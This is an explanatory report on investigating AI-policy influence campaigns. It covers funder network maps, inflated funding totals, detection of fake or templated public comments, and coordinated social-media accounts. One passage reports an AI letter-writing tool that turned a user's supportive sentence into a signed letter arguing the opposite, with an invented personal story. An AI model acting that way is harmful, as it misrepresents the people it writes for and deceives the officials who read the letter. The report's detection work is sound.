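- A board seat gives a person legal authority over an organisation, and may connect it to that person's employer.
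- A fellowship means that one organisation pays someone to work inside another.
- A co-signed letter records that people endorsed the same text, whether or not they have ever met.

Drawing all four kinds of link as identical lines gives a shared signature the same weight as a shared director. It also hides the direction of a grant, which, unlike a shared signature, runs from one party to the other. It is safer to draw a separate map for each kind of link and then check whether the same organisations sit close together in several of them.

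Analysts commonly describe a node's position with two measures. Degree is the number of links a node has. Betweenness is how often the node lies on the shortest routes between other nodes. For each pair of other nodes, the analyst works out what share of the shortest routes between them pass through the node, then adds up the shares:

betweenness of v = sum over all pairs (s, t) of (shortest routes from s to t through v ÷ all shortest routes from s to t)

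An organisation with high betweenness may be a broker that carries money or information between otherwise unconnected groups. The high score may also result from how the analyst defined the links.

### Six groups and two funders

Suppose funder P gives grants to groups A, B, C and D, and funder Q gives grants to C, D, E and F. The six groups have never been in contact. A map of the grants has eight links, each between a funder and a group.

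Investigators often simplify a map like this by removing the funders and linking any two groups that share one. P's four grantees form six pairs, and so do Q's. C–D is in both sets, so the new map has 11 of the 15 possible links among the six groups. It looks like a tight cluster, missing only the links from A and B to E and F.

C and D now look like its leaders, but only because each won grants from two funders. Each has a degree of 5, while the others have 3. The shortest routes from A or B to E or F run through either C or D, so C and D each get half of the routes for these four pairs. This gives each of them a betweenness of 2, while the other groups have 0.

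The problem grows quickly with the number of grantees, because a funder with n grantees creates n(n − 1)/2 links between them. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, counts 226 published AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025. If each grant had gone to a different recipient, that funder would have created 25,425 links in a year.

Keeping the funders on the map avoids this. It also lets the investigator record how much of a group's budget each funder supplies, which is more useful than the link alone. A group can risk displeasing P if P supplies 5 percent of its income, but probably not if P supplies 90 percent.

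### Farrell's map of climate groups

Researchers had already built such maps for climate policy. *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell, 2015) identified 164 organisations that promoted contrarian views on climate change and 4,556 people with ties to them. Farrell linked organisations that had ties to the same person, then used tax records to mark those that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations between 1993 and 2013.

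The organisations funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations had significantly higher betweenness. Neither the amount they received nor their total assets made a measurable difference. Farrell concludes that a tie to these donors marked entry into a smaller circle of influence. But the donors may have given to organisations that were already well connected. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know whether organisations became more central after their first grant.

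The map also doesn't distinguish links through shared board members from the many informal social, political, economic and scientific ties it includes. And because it contains only contrarian organisations, it can't show whether they were more closely connected than environmental groups were.

Farrell also collected what the organisations had published on climate change over the two decades, 40,785 documents in all, and measured how closely they resembled texts from three newspapers, US presidents and the floor of Congress. The method turns each text into a list of numbers based on the words in it, and compares two lists A and B by their cosine:

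cos(A, B) = A·B ÷ (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A score of 0 means no similarity and 1 means perfect similarity. The contrarian texts grew more like the newspapers and the presidents' words over time, but not more like speeches in Congress. Texts from organisations with ties to the two donors resembled the newspapers more than other organisations' texts did, even after Farrell controlled for the organisations' type, age, assets and centrality.

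Farrell attributes this to "network power", but the regressions give little support to this explanation. After controlling for donor ties, an organisation's centrality had no significant effect on its similarity to the news. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because each comparison used texts from the same year. Newspapers may have picked up the organisations' language, or both may have been writing about the same events. A companion paper on the same organisations found that those with corporate funding wrote about somewhat different themes, but this doesn't establish whether the money changed what they wrote.

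### Fellows in Congress

Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described a network of this kind in AI policy. It reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million to RAND, a large think tank, in spring 2023, and $97 million since 2019 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

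The people quoted in the article disputed what the payments bought, but none denied the payments. Three different kinds of link connect Open Philanthropy to a senator: its grant to Horizon, the salary Horizon pays the fellow, and the fellow's job in the senator's office. The phrase "took over Washington" makes sense only if control passes through all three.

In reply, Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. One Senate office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and another said its fellow had little to do with AI. RAND and the Georgetown center said funders had no influence over their conclusions.

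Politico found a document that weakens Horizon's reply. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added in the same document that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document suggests that Open Philanthropy initially wanted at least some fellows who shared its concerns, and it is more informative than the later denials because its readers were prospective applicants. It isn't evidence that anyone told fellows what to put in a bill.

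The article also describes an email that is more informative about advocacy than the grants are. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent a proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by another billionaire. Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final. The email is evidence of a private effort to persuade Congress. It contains no instruction from Open Philanthropy, although Open Philanthropy made its first grant of the year to RAND that same month.

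### The "doomer industrial complex"

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a much broader claim in November 2025. He argued that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured public distrust of AI, as *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* reports (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, traced much of their money to a few donors, and concluded that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots.

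There is good evidence that the field depends on a few donors. In the funder bulletin's figures for 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70 percent of the money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Coefficient Giving acknowledging that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". Such a funder can shape a field without giving orders, because groups it turns down may have nowhere else to go. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She may be wrong, but her accusation would be surprising if both organisations were part of a single coordinated operation.

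The case for central direction is weaker. Roytburg notes that the university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs on Weiss-Blatt's map share similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. Much of that language is older than the funding. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to a small community that formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and to years of argument on mailing lists and the blog LessWrong. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants only in 2011. Campos and Schiff also credit the community's closeness to major donors for part of its later rise, so the money probably helped spread ideas that people already held.

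As evidence that the money had an effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that this gap is almost no evidence about the effect of philanthropy. Comparing American opinion before and after the large grants would be a better test.

### Company money on the same map

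Any network looks centralised if the investigator starts from one funder's grant list, because every node is then linked to that funder. For a fairer map, an investigator could start with every think tank that testified or published on a particular bill and record each one's donors above some threshold. An industry-friendly group such as the Abundance Institute would then get the same treatment as the Georgetown center. Where a think tank doesn't publish its donors, the map should mark them as unknown instead of leaving them blank.

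The fellowship rule also has to apply to every funder. Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science fund congressional fellows too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and critic quoted in the Politico article, compared Open Philanthropy's approach to the network that former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built in Washington, calling it "the same playbook". Anthropic has since committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, according to TNW, so if each paid fellow counts as a link, it would soon be among the organizations with the most links on the map.

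Linking groups by shared funder can connect supposed opponents. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the backers of the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million for safety research. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the donors in Weiss-Blatt's account of the "doom" movement. Every researcher with a grant from the fund would therefore be linked to both the technology industry and the "doom" movement. The same method would link OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, to the Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

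### Brulle's $900 million

The totals that accompany these maps cause at least as much confusion. Climate policy again provides a well-documented example. In a 2014 study, the sociologist Robert Brulle examined 91 organisations in what he called the climate change counter-movement. Drexel University's press release for the study, *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, gives their combined income as just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. It includes Brulle's caution that most of the organisations worked on several issues, so not all of the income went to climate activities.

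The Guardian's headline was "Conservative groups spend $1bn a year to fight action on climate change". The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, objected that Brulle had measured income rather than spending and had not tried to separate out the part that concerned climate. Both objections are correct. Brulle's $900 million total would include the entire income of a think tank that spent only a tenth of its budget on climate.

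Brulle's figures for foundation grants are narrower. He found 5,299 grants from 140 foundations, worth $558 million over the eight years. According to the press release, identifiable foundation support averaged $64 million a year, about 7 percent of the organisations' income. Many of the grants paid for general support, so even these figures don't measure climate spending alone.

Funding maps and totals also yield fewer usable observations when researchers match them to other data. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* compared what think tanks had written with funding from the ten donors with the highest degree in Brulle's network. Matching the two datasets left only 14 observations.

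### The $43 billion machine

The Bull Moose Project published its report on Anthropic and effective altruism in late April 2026, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). Pledges of $37.8 billion make up 86 percent of the report's headline total, and the remaining $5.9 billion has already been given.

The $37.8 billion figure probably came from Transformer, which had published the same number by mid-March. Forbes had estimated that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owned about 1.8 percent of the company, and each had promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion, that came to roughly $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion for all seven. The co-founders can give the money to any cause, nobody can force them to give it, and its value changes with Anthropic's share price. The total is not evidence that any of the money had gone to political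 campaigns.

The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion total may include grants unrelated to AI policy. Almost two-thirds of it, $3.9 billion, came from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of global health and animal welfare that has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, made in August 2026, is paying for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). That grant came too late for the Bull Moose report, but a total of everything Coefficient Giving had funded would include earlier grants for the same purpose.

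Descriptions of the money changed as the figures spread. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti describes the $5.9 billion as $6 billion spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The report's own figure for political giving is $611 million, about a tenth of that. The New York Post, quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, introduced the figures by saying that "doomers have been spending a fortune".

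The Bull Moose Project may have undercounted Coefficient Giving's grants. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving had given away $7 billion by September, which is $3.1 billion more than the Bull Moose Project's April figure. Coefficient Giving expected to give $2 billion in all of 2026, so grants made since April can't explain the difference. The April figure may leave out grants that Coefficient Giving doesn't publish.

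The $40 billion in Smith's headline is also easy to misuse. It is an estimate of how much donors might give to all causes each year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public and their shareholders donated a tenth of the resulting charitable assets annually. Buzzetti also writes of "another $40 billion", but means the co-founders' one-off pledge, rounded up.

### Weiss-Blatt's totals

Weiss-Blatt has published several totals for money going to work on existential risk from AI, which are more relevant here than the Bull Moose Project's. The total was half a billion dollars since 2014 in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI debate, and more than $1 billion by November 2025. In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt added $2,034 million, $486.2 million, $216 million, $112.4 million and $30 million to reach about $2.879 billion.

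The addition is correct, and Weiss-Blatt says that the latest total mixes past grants, transfers and projections. Anyone who repeats it as money spent leaves out that warning. The mix also means that the three totals can't be used to measure growth, because some of the apparent near-tripling in a year could come from counting money that nobody had yet given.

Transfers between organisations can also cause the same money to be counted more than once. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, has initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. Suppose Moskovitz gives it $1 million, and it passes the money to a research group. The donor's records, the programme's grants and the research group's accounts will each show $1 million, so adding all three gives $3 million. Counting either what the original donors gave or what the final recipients got, but not both, avoids this.

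Money that recipients later had to return also needs to be subtracted from any total based on the original grant announcements. For example, grants from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were subject to clawback after FTX collapsed in 2022.

### One period, one purpose, each dollar once

These errors suggest that a total should cover one period and one purpose, include only money already spent, and count each dollar once. Grants that a funder has paid out can count as spent, provided the investigator doesn't also add what the grantees spent.

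The funder bulletin comes closest to meeting the rule for AI safety. Its 2025 figures total roughly $550 million, but several are estimates, and the compiler warns that some money is counted in more than one row. One fund's $10 million appears to be a yearly average of what it raised, since it hasn't reported how much it gave away. Longview Philanthropy's $60 million is money it "directed", much of it by advising other donors, who may list the same gifts themselves. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving, however, may be too low because it covers only published grants.

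Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave out $1.25 billion in the same year. This is consistent with the bulletin. Coefficient Giving alone reportedly gave about $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, so it could account for most of the $1.25 billion, and much of that total would be unrelated to AI.

The table applies the rule to these totals and to two from the industry side, which earlier sections examined.

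| Total | Period | Purpose | Spent? | Each dollar once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull Moose Project: $43 billion | Past and future | All causes | Mostly pledged | Unclear |
| Weiss-Blatt: $2.879 billion | Past and future | Existential risk from AI | Partly projected | Doubtful, as it includes transfers |
| Pirate Wires: $1.25 billion | 2025 | Apparently all causes | Yes | Unclear |
| *AI safety funder bulletin*: about $550 million | 2025 | AI safety, including research | Mostly | Some repeats |
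| Leading the Future's announcements: more than $140 million | August 2025 to spring 2026 | Influencing AI policy | Partly promised | Yes |
| Eleven technology companies' lobbying: $105 million | 2025 | All subjects | Yes | Yes |

These figures can't be compared to show which side is buying more influence. The bulletin's total is the closest to an annual figure for AI safety, but it includes a great deal of funding for technical research. Redwood Research alone received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The companies' $105 million isn't limited to AI, and it excludes their advertising and gifts to think tanks.

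Counting the industry's money by the Bull Moose Project's method would be just as misleading. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity. At the $380 billion valuation, that would add $19 billion to the industry's total, though the pledge doesn't measure Anthropic's political spending. The bulletin also forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, will provide $250 million for AI safety in 2026. An accuser could count that money toward either camp's total, or both.

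Election spending is the easiest to compare fairly because both sides report it to the same agency. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future looked overwhelming at its launch but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. The network has spent $37.6 million on elections, according to Citation Needed, compared with about $26.4 million for the three committees tied to Public First Action. The two counts may not end on the same day, and they leave out Meta's super PACs, which would widen the industry's lead. Even so, the ratio of about three to two is very different from what either side's headline total suggests.

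## Checking whether public comments and letters are genuine

Campaigns can also pay for the appearance of public support. US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and legislators treat letters from constituents as a sign of what voters want, so a sponsor benefits from appearing to have many supporters. Thousands of near-identical letters probably come from a campaign, but that doesn't necessarily mean the campaign is dishonest.

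### Form letters, stolen names and invented people

A form letter is written by an organisation and sent by real people who agree to it. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* asks supporters to send one in favour of limits on gas heaters. Food & Water Watch's *Don’t Roll Back Public Comments* offers one opposing a federal plan to drop public comment requirements for some air permits, including permits for AI data centres. Both organisations put their names on the page and people sign knowingly, so a thousand identical copies would not be evidence of fraud. An agency may still give them less weight than letters people wrote themselves, because sending a form letter takes little effort.

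It is fraud to send a letter in a real person's name without their consent, or to sign it with the name of someone who doesn't exist. Reading the text is often not enough to detect this, because a fraudulent letter can match a genuine form letter word for word.

### Finding copies and templates

To find letters with a common source, investigators compare short runs of words. Suppose a legislator receives these two sentences about the audit bill that Halden, the hypothetical software company, opposes:

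- Yearly audits would hurt small employers in our state.
- Yearly audits would hurt small businesses in our state.

The comparison has four steps:

1. Split each sentence into every run of three consecutive words. Each has seven, starting with "yearly audits would" and "audits would hurt".
2. Count the runs that appear in both. There are four: the first three and "in our state".
3. Divide by the number of different runs in the two sentences together, which is 7 + 7 − 4 = 10. The result, 0.4, is their Jaccard similarity.
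4. After doing this for every pair of letters, link the pairs that score above a threshold, such as 0.8. Each connected group of letters is a cluster.

In symbols, where A and B are the two sets of runs:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The score is low here only because the sentences are short. Two 200-word letters that differ by one word in the middle would normally share 195 of their 198 runs and score 0.97. Someone also has to do some reading within the clusters, because if letter A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in the same cluster even if A and C have little in common.

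Comparing every pair of comments is impractical when 22 million comments make about 242 trillion pairs. MinHash reduces the work by giving each run of words a random-looking number and keeping the lowest number in each comment. The chance that two comments have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with a hundred different numberings gives each comment a fingerprint of a hundred numbers, and the software compares only comments whose fingerprints partly match.

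Fill-in-the-blank templates can make letters differ enough to fall below the similarity threshold. A template might begin "As a [parent/taxpayer/shop owner], I am [worried/alarmed/troubled]". With ten blanks and four choices for each, it could produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, different letters. An investigator can find the template by lining up letters that share some wording and looking for positions where only a few alternatives appear. Replacing those words with a marker makes the letters identical. Software that fills the blanks at random uses each choice about equally often, whereas most people who send a form letter leave it unchanged and a few add a paragraph of their own. In 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao used clustering to find about 1.3 million comments on US internet rules assembled from interchangeable phrases.

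Shared mistakes can also help trace letters to a common source. The letter on Food & Water Watch's page misspells "Environmental" in its first line, so a batch of letters to the agency with the same misspelling would probably have come from that page.

These methods don't work well on letters that an AI model writes individually. "Annual reviews could sink the family firms I buy from" makes much the same point as the two sentences above, but its similarity to both is zero and it has no blanks to find. Software can group letters by meaning instead, but people who share an opinion also write letters that mean the same thing. Detecting AI-written prose wouldn't show whether a letter is genuine either, because many people honestly use AI to help them write.

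Officials are unlikely to notice whether a person or an AI wrote a letter. In a 2020 experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model that wrote far worse than current ones, wrote the rest. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower. A reply doesn't prove that an office believed a constituent wrote the email, but few offices would knowingly answer one written by AI.

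### The net neutrality comments

The best-documented case of comment fraud occurred in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. Based on HuffPost's breakdown, the two sides had about equal numbers of fake comments.

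| Source | Fake comments | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people, without consent |
| One 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented by software |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal | Invented by software |

Broadband for America, an industry-funded nonprofit, spent $4.2 million on the comment campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. It paid marketing firms to recruit real supporters, mostly by showing people the appeal alongside offers such as discounted children's films. The firms made up people's consent instead. One comment carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. The campaign also produced about half a million fake letters to Congress (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

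BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* traces work that Broadband for America contracted out, through a political consultancy and a second company, to a small advertising firm, which BuzzFeed News identified as LCX Digital. The firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people, but it had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records stolen in a data breach, and most of the rest from an earlier FCC campaign.

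James's investigation proved that the industry paid for the campaign and hid its role. An executive's email showed that the campaign was meant to let the FCC's chairman talk about the large number of comments on his side. But James found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew about the fraud, and did not find that they had broken New York law. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that the campaign's organisers ignored several warning signs. The evidence therefore supports accusing the industry of secretly paying for a campaign that turned out to be fraudulent, but not of ordering the fraud.

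Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties in 2021, and LCX and two others agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The first three had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns.

### Two campaigns against California air rules

In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against rules that would have discouraged sales of gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments, when most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which sells what it calls an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, to generate them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, members of another air district's board received emails through a similar platform, Speak4. The sponsor there was the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council,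 a business group. (It is a different organisation from Common Sense Media.)

The table separates what reporters and officials have established from what critics allege. Its main sources are a Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*; Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*; and a Sierra Club press release, published by CleanTechnica as *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities* (2026).

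| Claim | CiviClick, Los Angeles region | Speak4, Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| The platform sent the messages | Shown, for more than 20,000 | Shown, for 85 |
| Some people had not agreed to send them | Three people said so | At least ten people said so |
| Most of the messages were fraudulent | Not shown | Not shown |
| AI wrote them | Alleged; CiviClick's chief executive denies it | Alleged; Speak4 advertises its use of AI |
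| An energy company paid | Alleged; Klink did not answer when asked who paid | Alleged; Chevron gave the Bay Area Council money for an unknown purpose |

Headlines have claimed more than this evidence supports. A Government Technology headline calls the comments "AI-generated", but the article explains that nobody knows how the campaign used AI. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, made the same claim about more than 20,000 comments in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). A month earlier, in *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026), it had acknowledged that nobody knew who funded the campaign, how extensive it was or whether anyone had broken the law.

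The evidence about CiviClick's funding is weak. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. But the firm has more than 100 clients, and Klink also runs his own business.

Some of the messages were odd. One thanked the regulator's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from a single CiviClick email address under different people's names. Both could be innocent, since a real person might sign a badly drafted letter without reading it, and a platform might forward its users' letters from one address.

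Klink also said CiviClick had guaranteed a number of messages and reached its targets early. The marketing firms in the net neutrality case had invented consent to meet their targets, so a guarantee like this is a good reason to check for fraud, though not evidence of it. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so it would have needed only about one in 25 to respond. But when two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails.

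Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, writes that at least 85 Bay Area letters were not written or sent by concerned locals, but 85 is the number of emails a watchdog group obtained through a records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of them were sent without the named person's consent. Ten forged letters are serious, and there may be more, but the other 75 could be ordinary form letters.

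Green also reports that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, after the Chronicle exposed the emails in March. Chevron is a member of the council, and neither organization would explain the payment, so it may have supported the council's later campaigning against the rules or something else.

It is also unclear whether the comments decided either outcome. Klink boasted in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have an obvious reason to say so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the Los Angeles rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In the Bay Area, the district's staff recommended a one-year delay, but the rule on water heaters was still moving forward in November, according to Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air.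 Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026).

### Neighbors for Strong Communities

In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, hoping they would ask the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to settle his lawsuit against Paramount's proposed takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. A film archive producer who opposed the takeover tried the group's letter-writing tool and described the result in The Contrarian. The producer entered one sentence thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. The tool returned a letter, signed with the producer's name, that urged Bonta to drop his opposition. The letter also described a painful memory of looking for work, which the producer had never mentioned.

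The writer is on one side of the dispute, and one test can't show how many other people's views the tool reversed. But Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group and founded the company that supplies its software, conceded that the test had "uncovered something that should not have happened". The group then closed the tool, the producer reported in a second article in The Contrarian. Kelly says the campaign is independent of Paramount but won't say who pays for it.

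The second article also describes an earlier campaign by the group in favour of surveillance cameras in Knoxville, Tennessee. One resident said that when visitors to the website gave answers supporting the cameras, it sent messages to the county commission in their names. If visitors hadn't agreed to that, it would be the same fraud as in the net neutrality case. However, the claim is based on a single second-hand account.

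The letters to Bonta are harder to classify. The sender is real and can read the draft before sending it, so a careless user might knowingly send a letter with an invented life story. Bonta's decision to settle the case is poor evidence that the letters worked. Manfredi (2026), in *Rob Bonta 'Vehemently and Respectfully Disagrees' That He 'Caved'*, reports other pressure at the time, including a threat by Paramount's chief executive to leave the state, and Bonta denied that it influenced him.

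California law already forbids lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating a false appearance of public support, or from writing to state officials in the name of an invented person or of a real person who hasn't consented. The bill AB 1736 would extend the ban to organisations that employ lobbyists, as the California Legislature explains in its analysis. An Assembly committee approved the bill 13–0 in April 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1736* (2026).

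The bill would close a gap that lets a company run such a campaign itself. But it covers messages to state officials, and air districts are regional bodies, so it probably would not have applied to either campaign over gas heaters. It also would not do much about tools like the one Kelly's group used. Kelly is a registered lobbyist, so the existing ban already applies to him, but someone who reads a draft and presses "send" has arguably consented to the message.

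A second bill, SB 1159, would establish that an AI system is not a "person" with a right to submit comments. The legislature sent it to the governor on August 28, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). It addresses automated agents that write to officials on their own, rather than people who lend their names to AI-written letters.

### Asking the people who signed

The most reliable check is to draw a random sample from all the letters, not just the suspicious ones, show each signatory the letter and ask whether they agreed to send it. This works even when AI has worded every letter differently. It helps to ask separately whether the letter reflects their views, because someone could have agreed to send a letter like the one in the producer's test without sharing the views in it.

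Suppose 150 people answer and 12 deny sending the letter. The estimated share of fraudulent letters is 12 ÷ 150, or 8 percent. The Wilson formula gives a range around that estimate, where p is the share who deny it, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The result is about 4.6 to 13.5 percent, or roughly 900 to 2,700 fraudulent letters in a set of 20,000. The width of the range depends on the number of answers and hardly at all on the size of the set, so 150 answers would be about as informative for 20 million letters.

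This calculation assumes that the people who answer are like those who don't. Suppose the investigator contacted 400 people to get those 150 answers. The true share of fraudulent letters in the sample would be 3 percent if all 250 people who didn't answer had sent the letters under their names, and 65.5 percent if none had. Non-response can therefore matter much more than the margin of error.

The Los Angeles regulator contacted 172 people whose names were on comments, and only five replied. Two confirmed their letters and three denied them. If those five were typical of the 172, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of fraudulent letters is about 23 to 88 percent. Without that assumption, the share could have been anywhere from 2 to 99 percent. The three denials therefore don't prove that most of the letters were fake, and the regulator was right to call its check inconclusive.

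Non-response could bias the estimated share of fake letters in either direction. People who discover that someone has used their name may be angry and eager to reply, which would inflate the estimate. Invented people never reply, which would lower it, so the investigator should record addresses that don't exist instead of dropping them. Some people deny sending a real letter because they have forgotten a form they filled in months earlier. Contacting people within days of their letters helps prevent this, and following up by phone or post helps reduce non-response. If people who answer only after several attempts deny their letters about as often as those who answer at once, non-response is less likely to have biased the estimate.

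### Comments on AI policy

The cases of fraud and suspected fraud described above concerned internet rules, gas heaters, a pipeline, surveillance cameras and a film merger. They show that the methods are cheap and available to anyone campaigning over AI, but not that any particular AI campaign has used them.

The US government's consultation on its AI Action Plan drew more than 10,000 comments in early 2025, which would be a manageable number to audit. Outsiders can look for copies and templates in the published text. The agency that collected the comments can contact the signatories more easily, because it is more likely to have their email addresses. A large cluster of matching comments would not be suspicious in itself. If a thousand illustrators sent the same paragraph objecting to AI companies' use of their work, it would most likely be a form letter from an artists' group.

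An auditor could sample the clusters more heavily than the other comments, as long as the final estimate weighted each group by its share of all comments. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 comments were in clusters, and 10 percent of the people sampled from the clusters denied writing their comments, compared with 2 percent of the others. The estimate for the whole consultation would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent. Pooling two samples of equal size without weighting would give 6 percent, which is too high.

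## Finding accounts that act together on social media

Investigators look for social media accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. They rely on behavior because many accounts don't list a name or address, whereas letters to an agency usually do, which lets investigators contact the supposed signers. Similar behavior can reveal a group but seldom reveals who runs it.

### Building a similarity network

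A similarity network is a graph that joins two accounts when their behaviour is more alike than a set threshold. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for building one:

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people would seldom share, such as posting the same link within a minute of each other.
2. Drop accounts that post too little to judge.
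3. Score every pair of accounts by how much their behaviour overlaps.
4. Discard pairs that score below a threshold, and join the rest.
5. Extract the clusters of joined accounts.
6. Read what the accounts in each cluster posted.

Nearly every step in finding coordinated accounts involves a choice that can change the result. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on the subject. These choices differ widely across the 125 papers covered in its 2026 update.

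| Choice | Options researchers have used | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Same retweet, link, hashtag, image or text | Rarer behaviour produces fewer chance matches but catches fewer campaigns |
| Minimum activity | Five images, eight tweets or ten retweets | A higher minimum removes lucky matches, but also accounts that a campaign used only a few times |
| Time window | One second to more than a week | A short window catches software and copying and pasting. A long one also catches people reading the same news |
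| Score | Number of matches, or a score that discounts popular items | Simple counting can make fans of the same celebrity look coordinated |
| Threshold | A fixed score, or the top 0.5 or 1 percent of links in the network | A higher threshold flags fewer innocent accounts and misses more guilty ones |
| Clusters | All connected accounts, or only closely knit groups | Keeping every connection can chain strangers together |

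A score that discounts popular items usually multiplies each match by the logarithm of the ratio of total accounts to accounts that shared the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a link shared by 500 gets a weight of about 0.7, and a link shared by five gets about 5.3.

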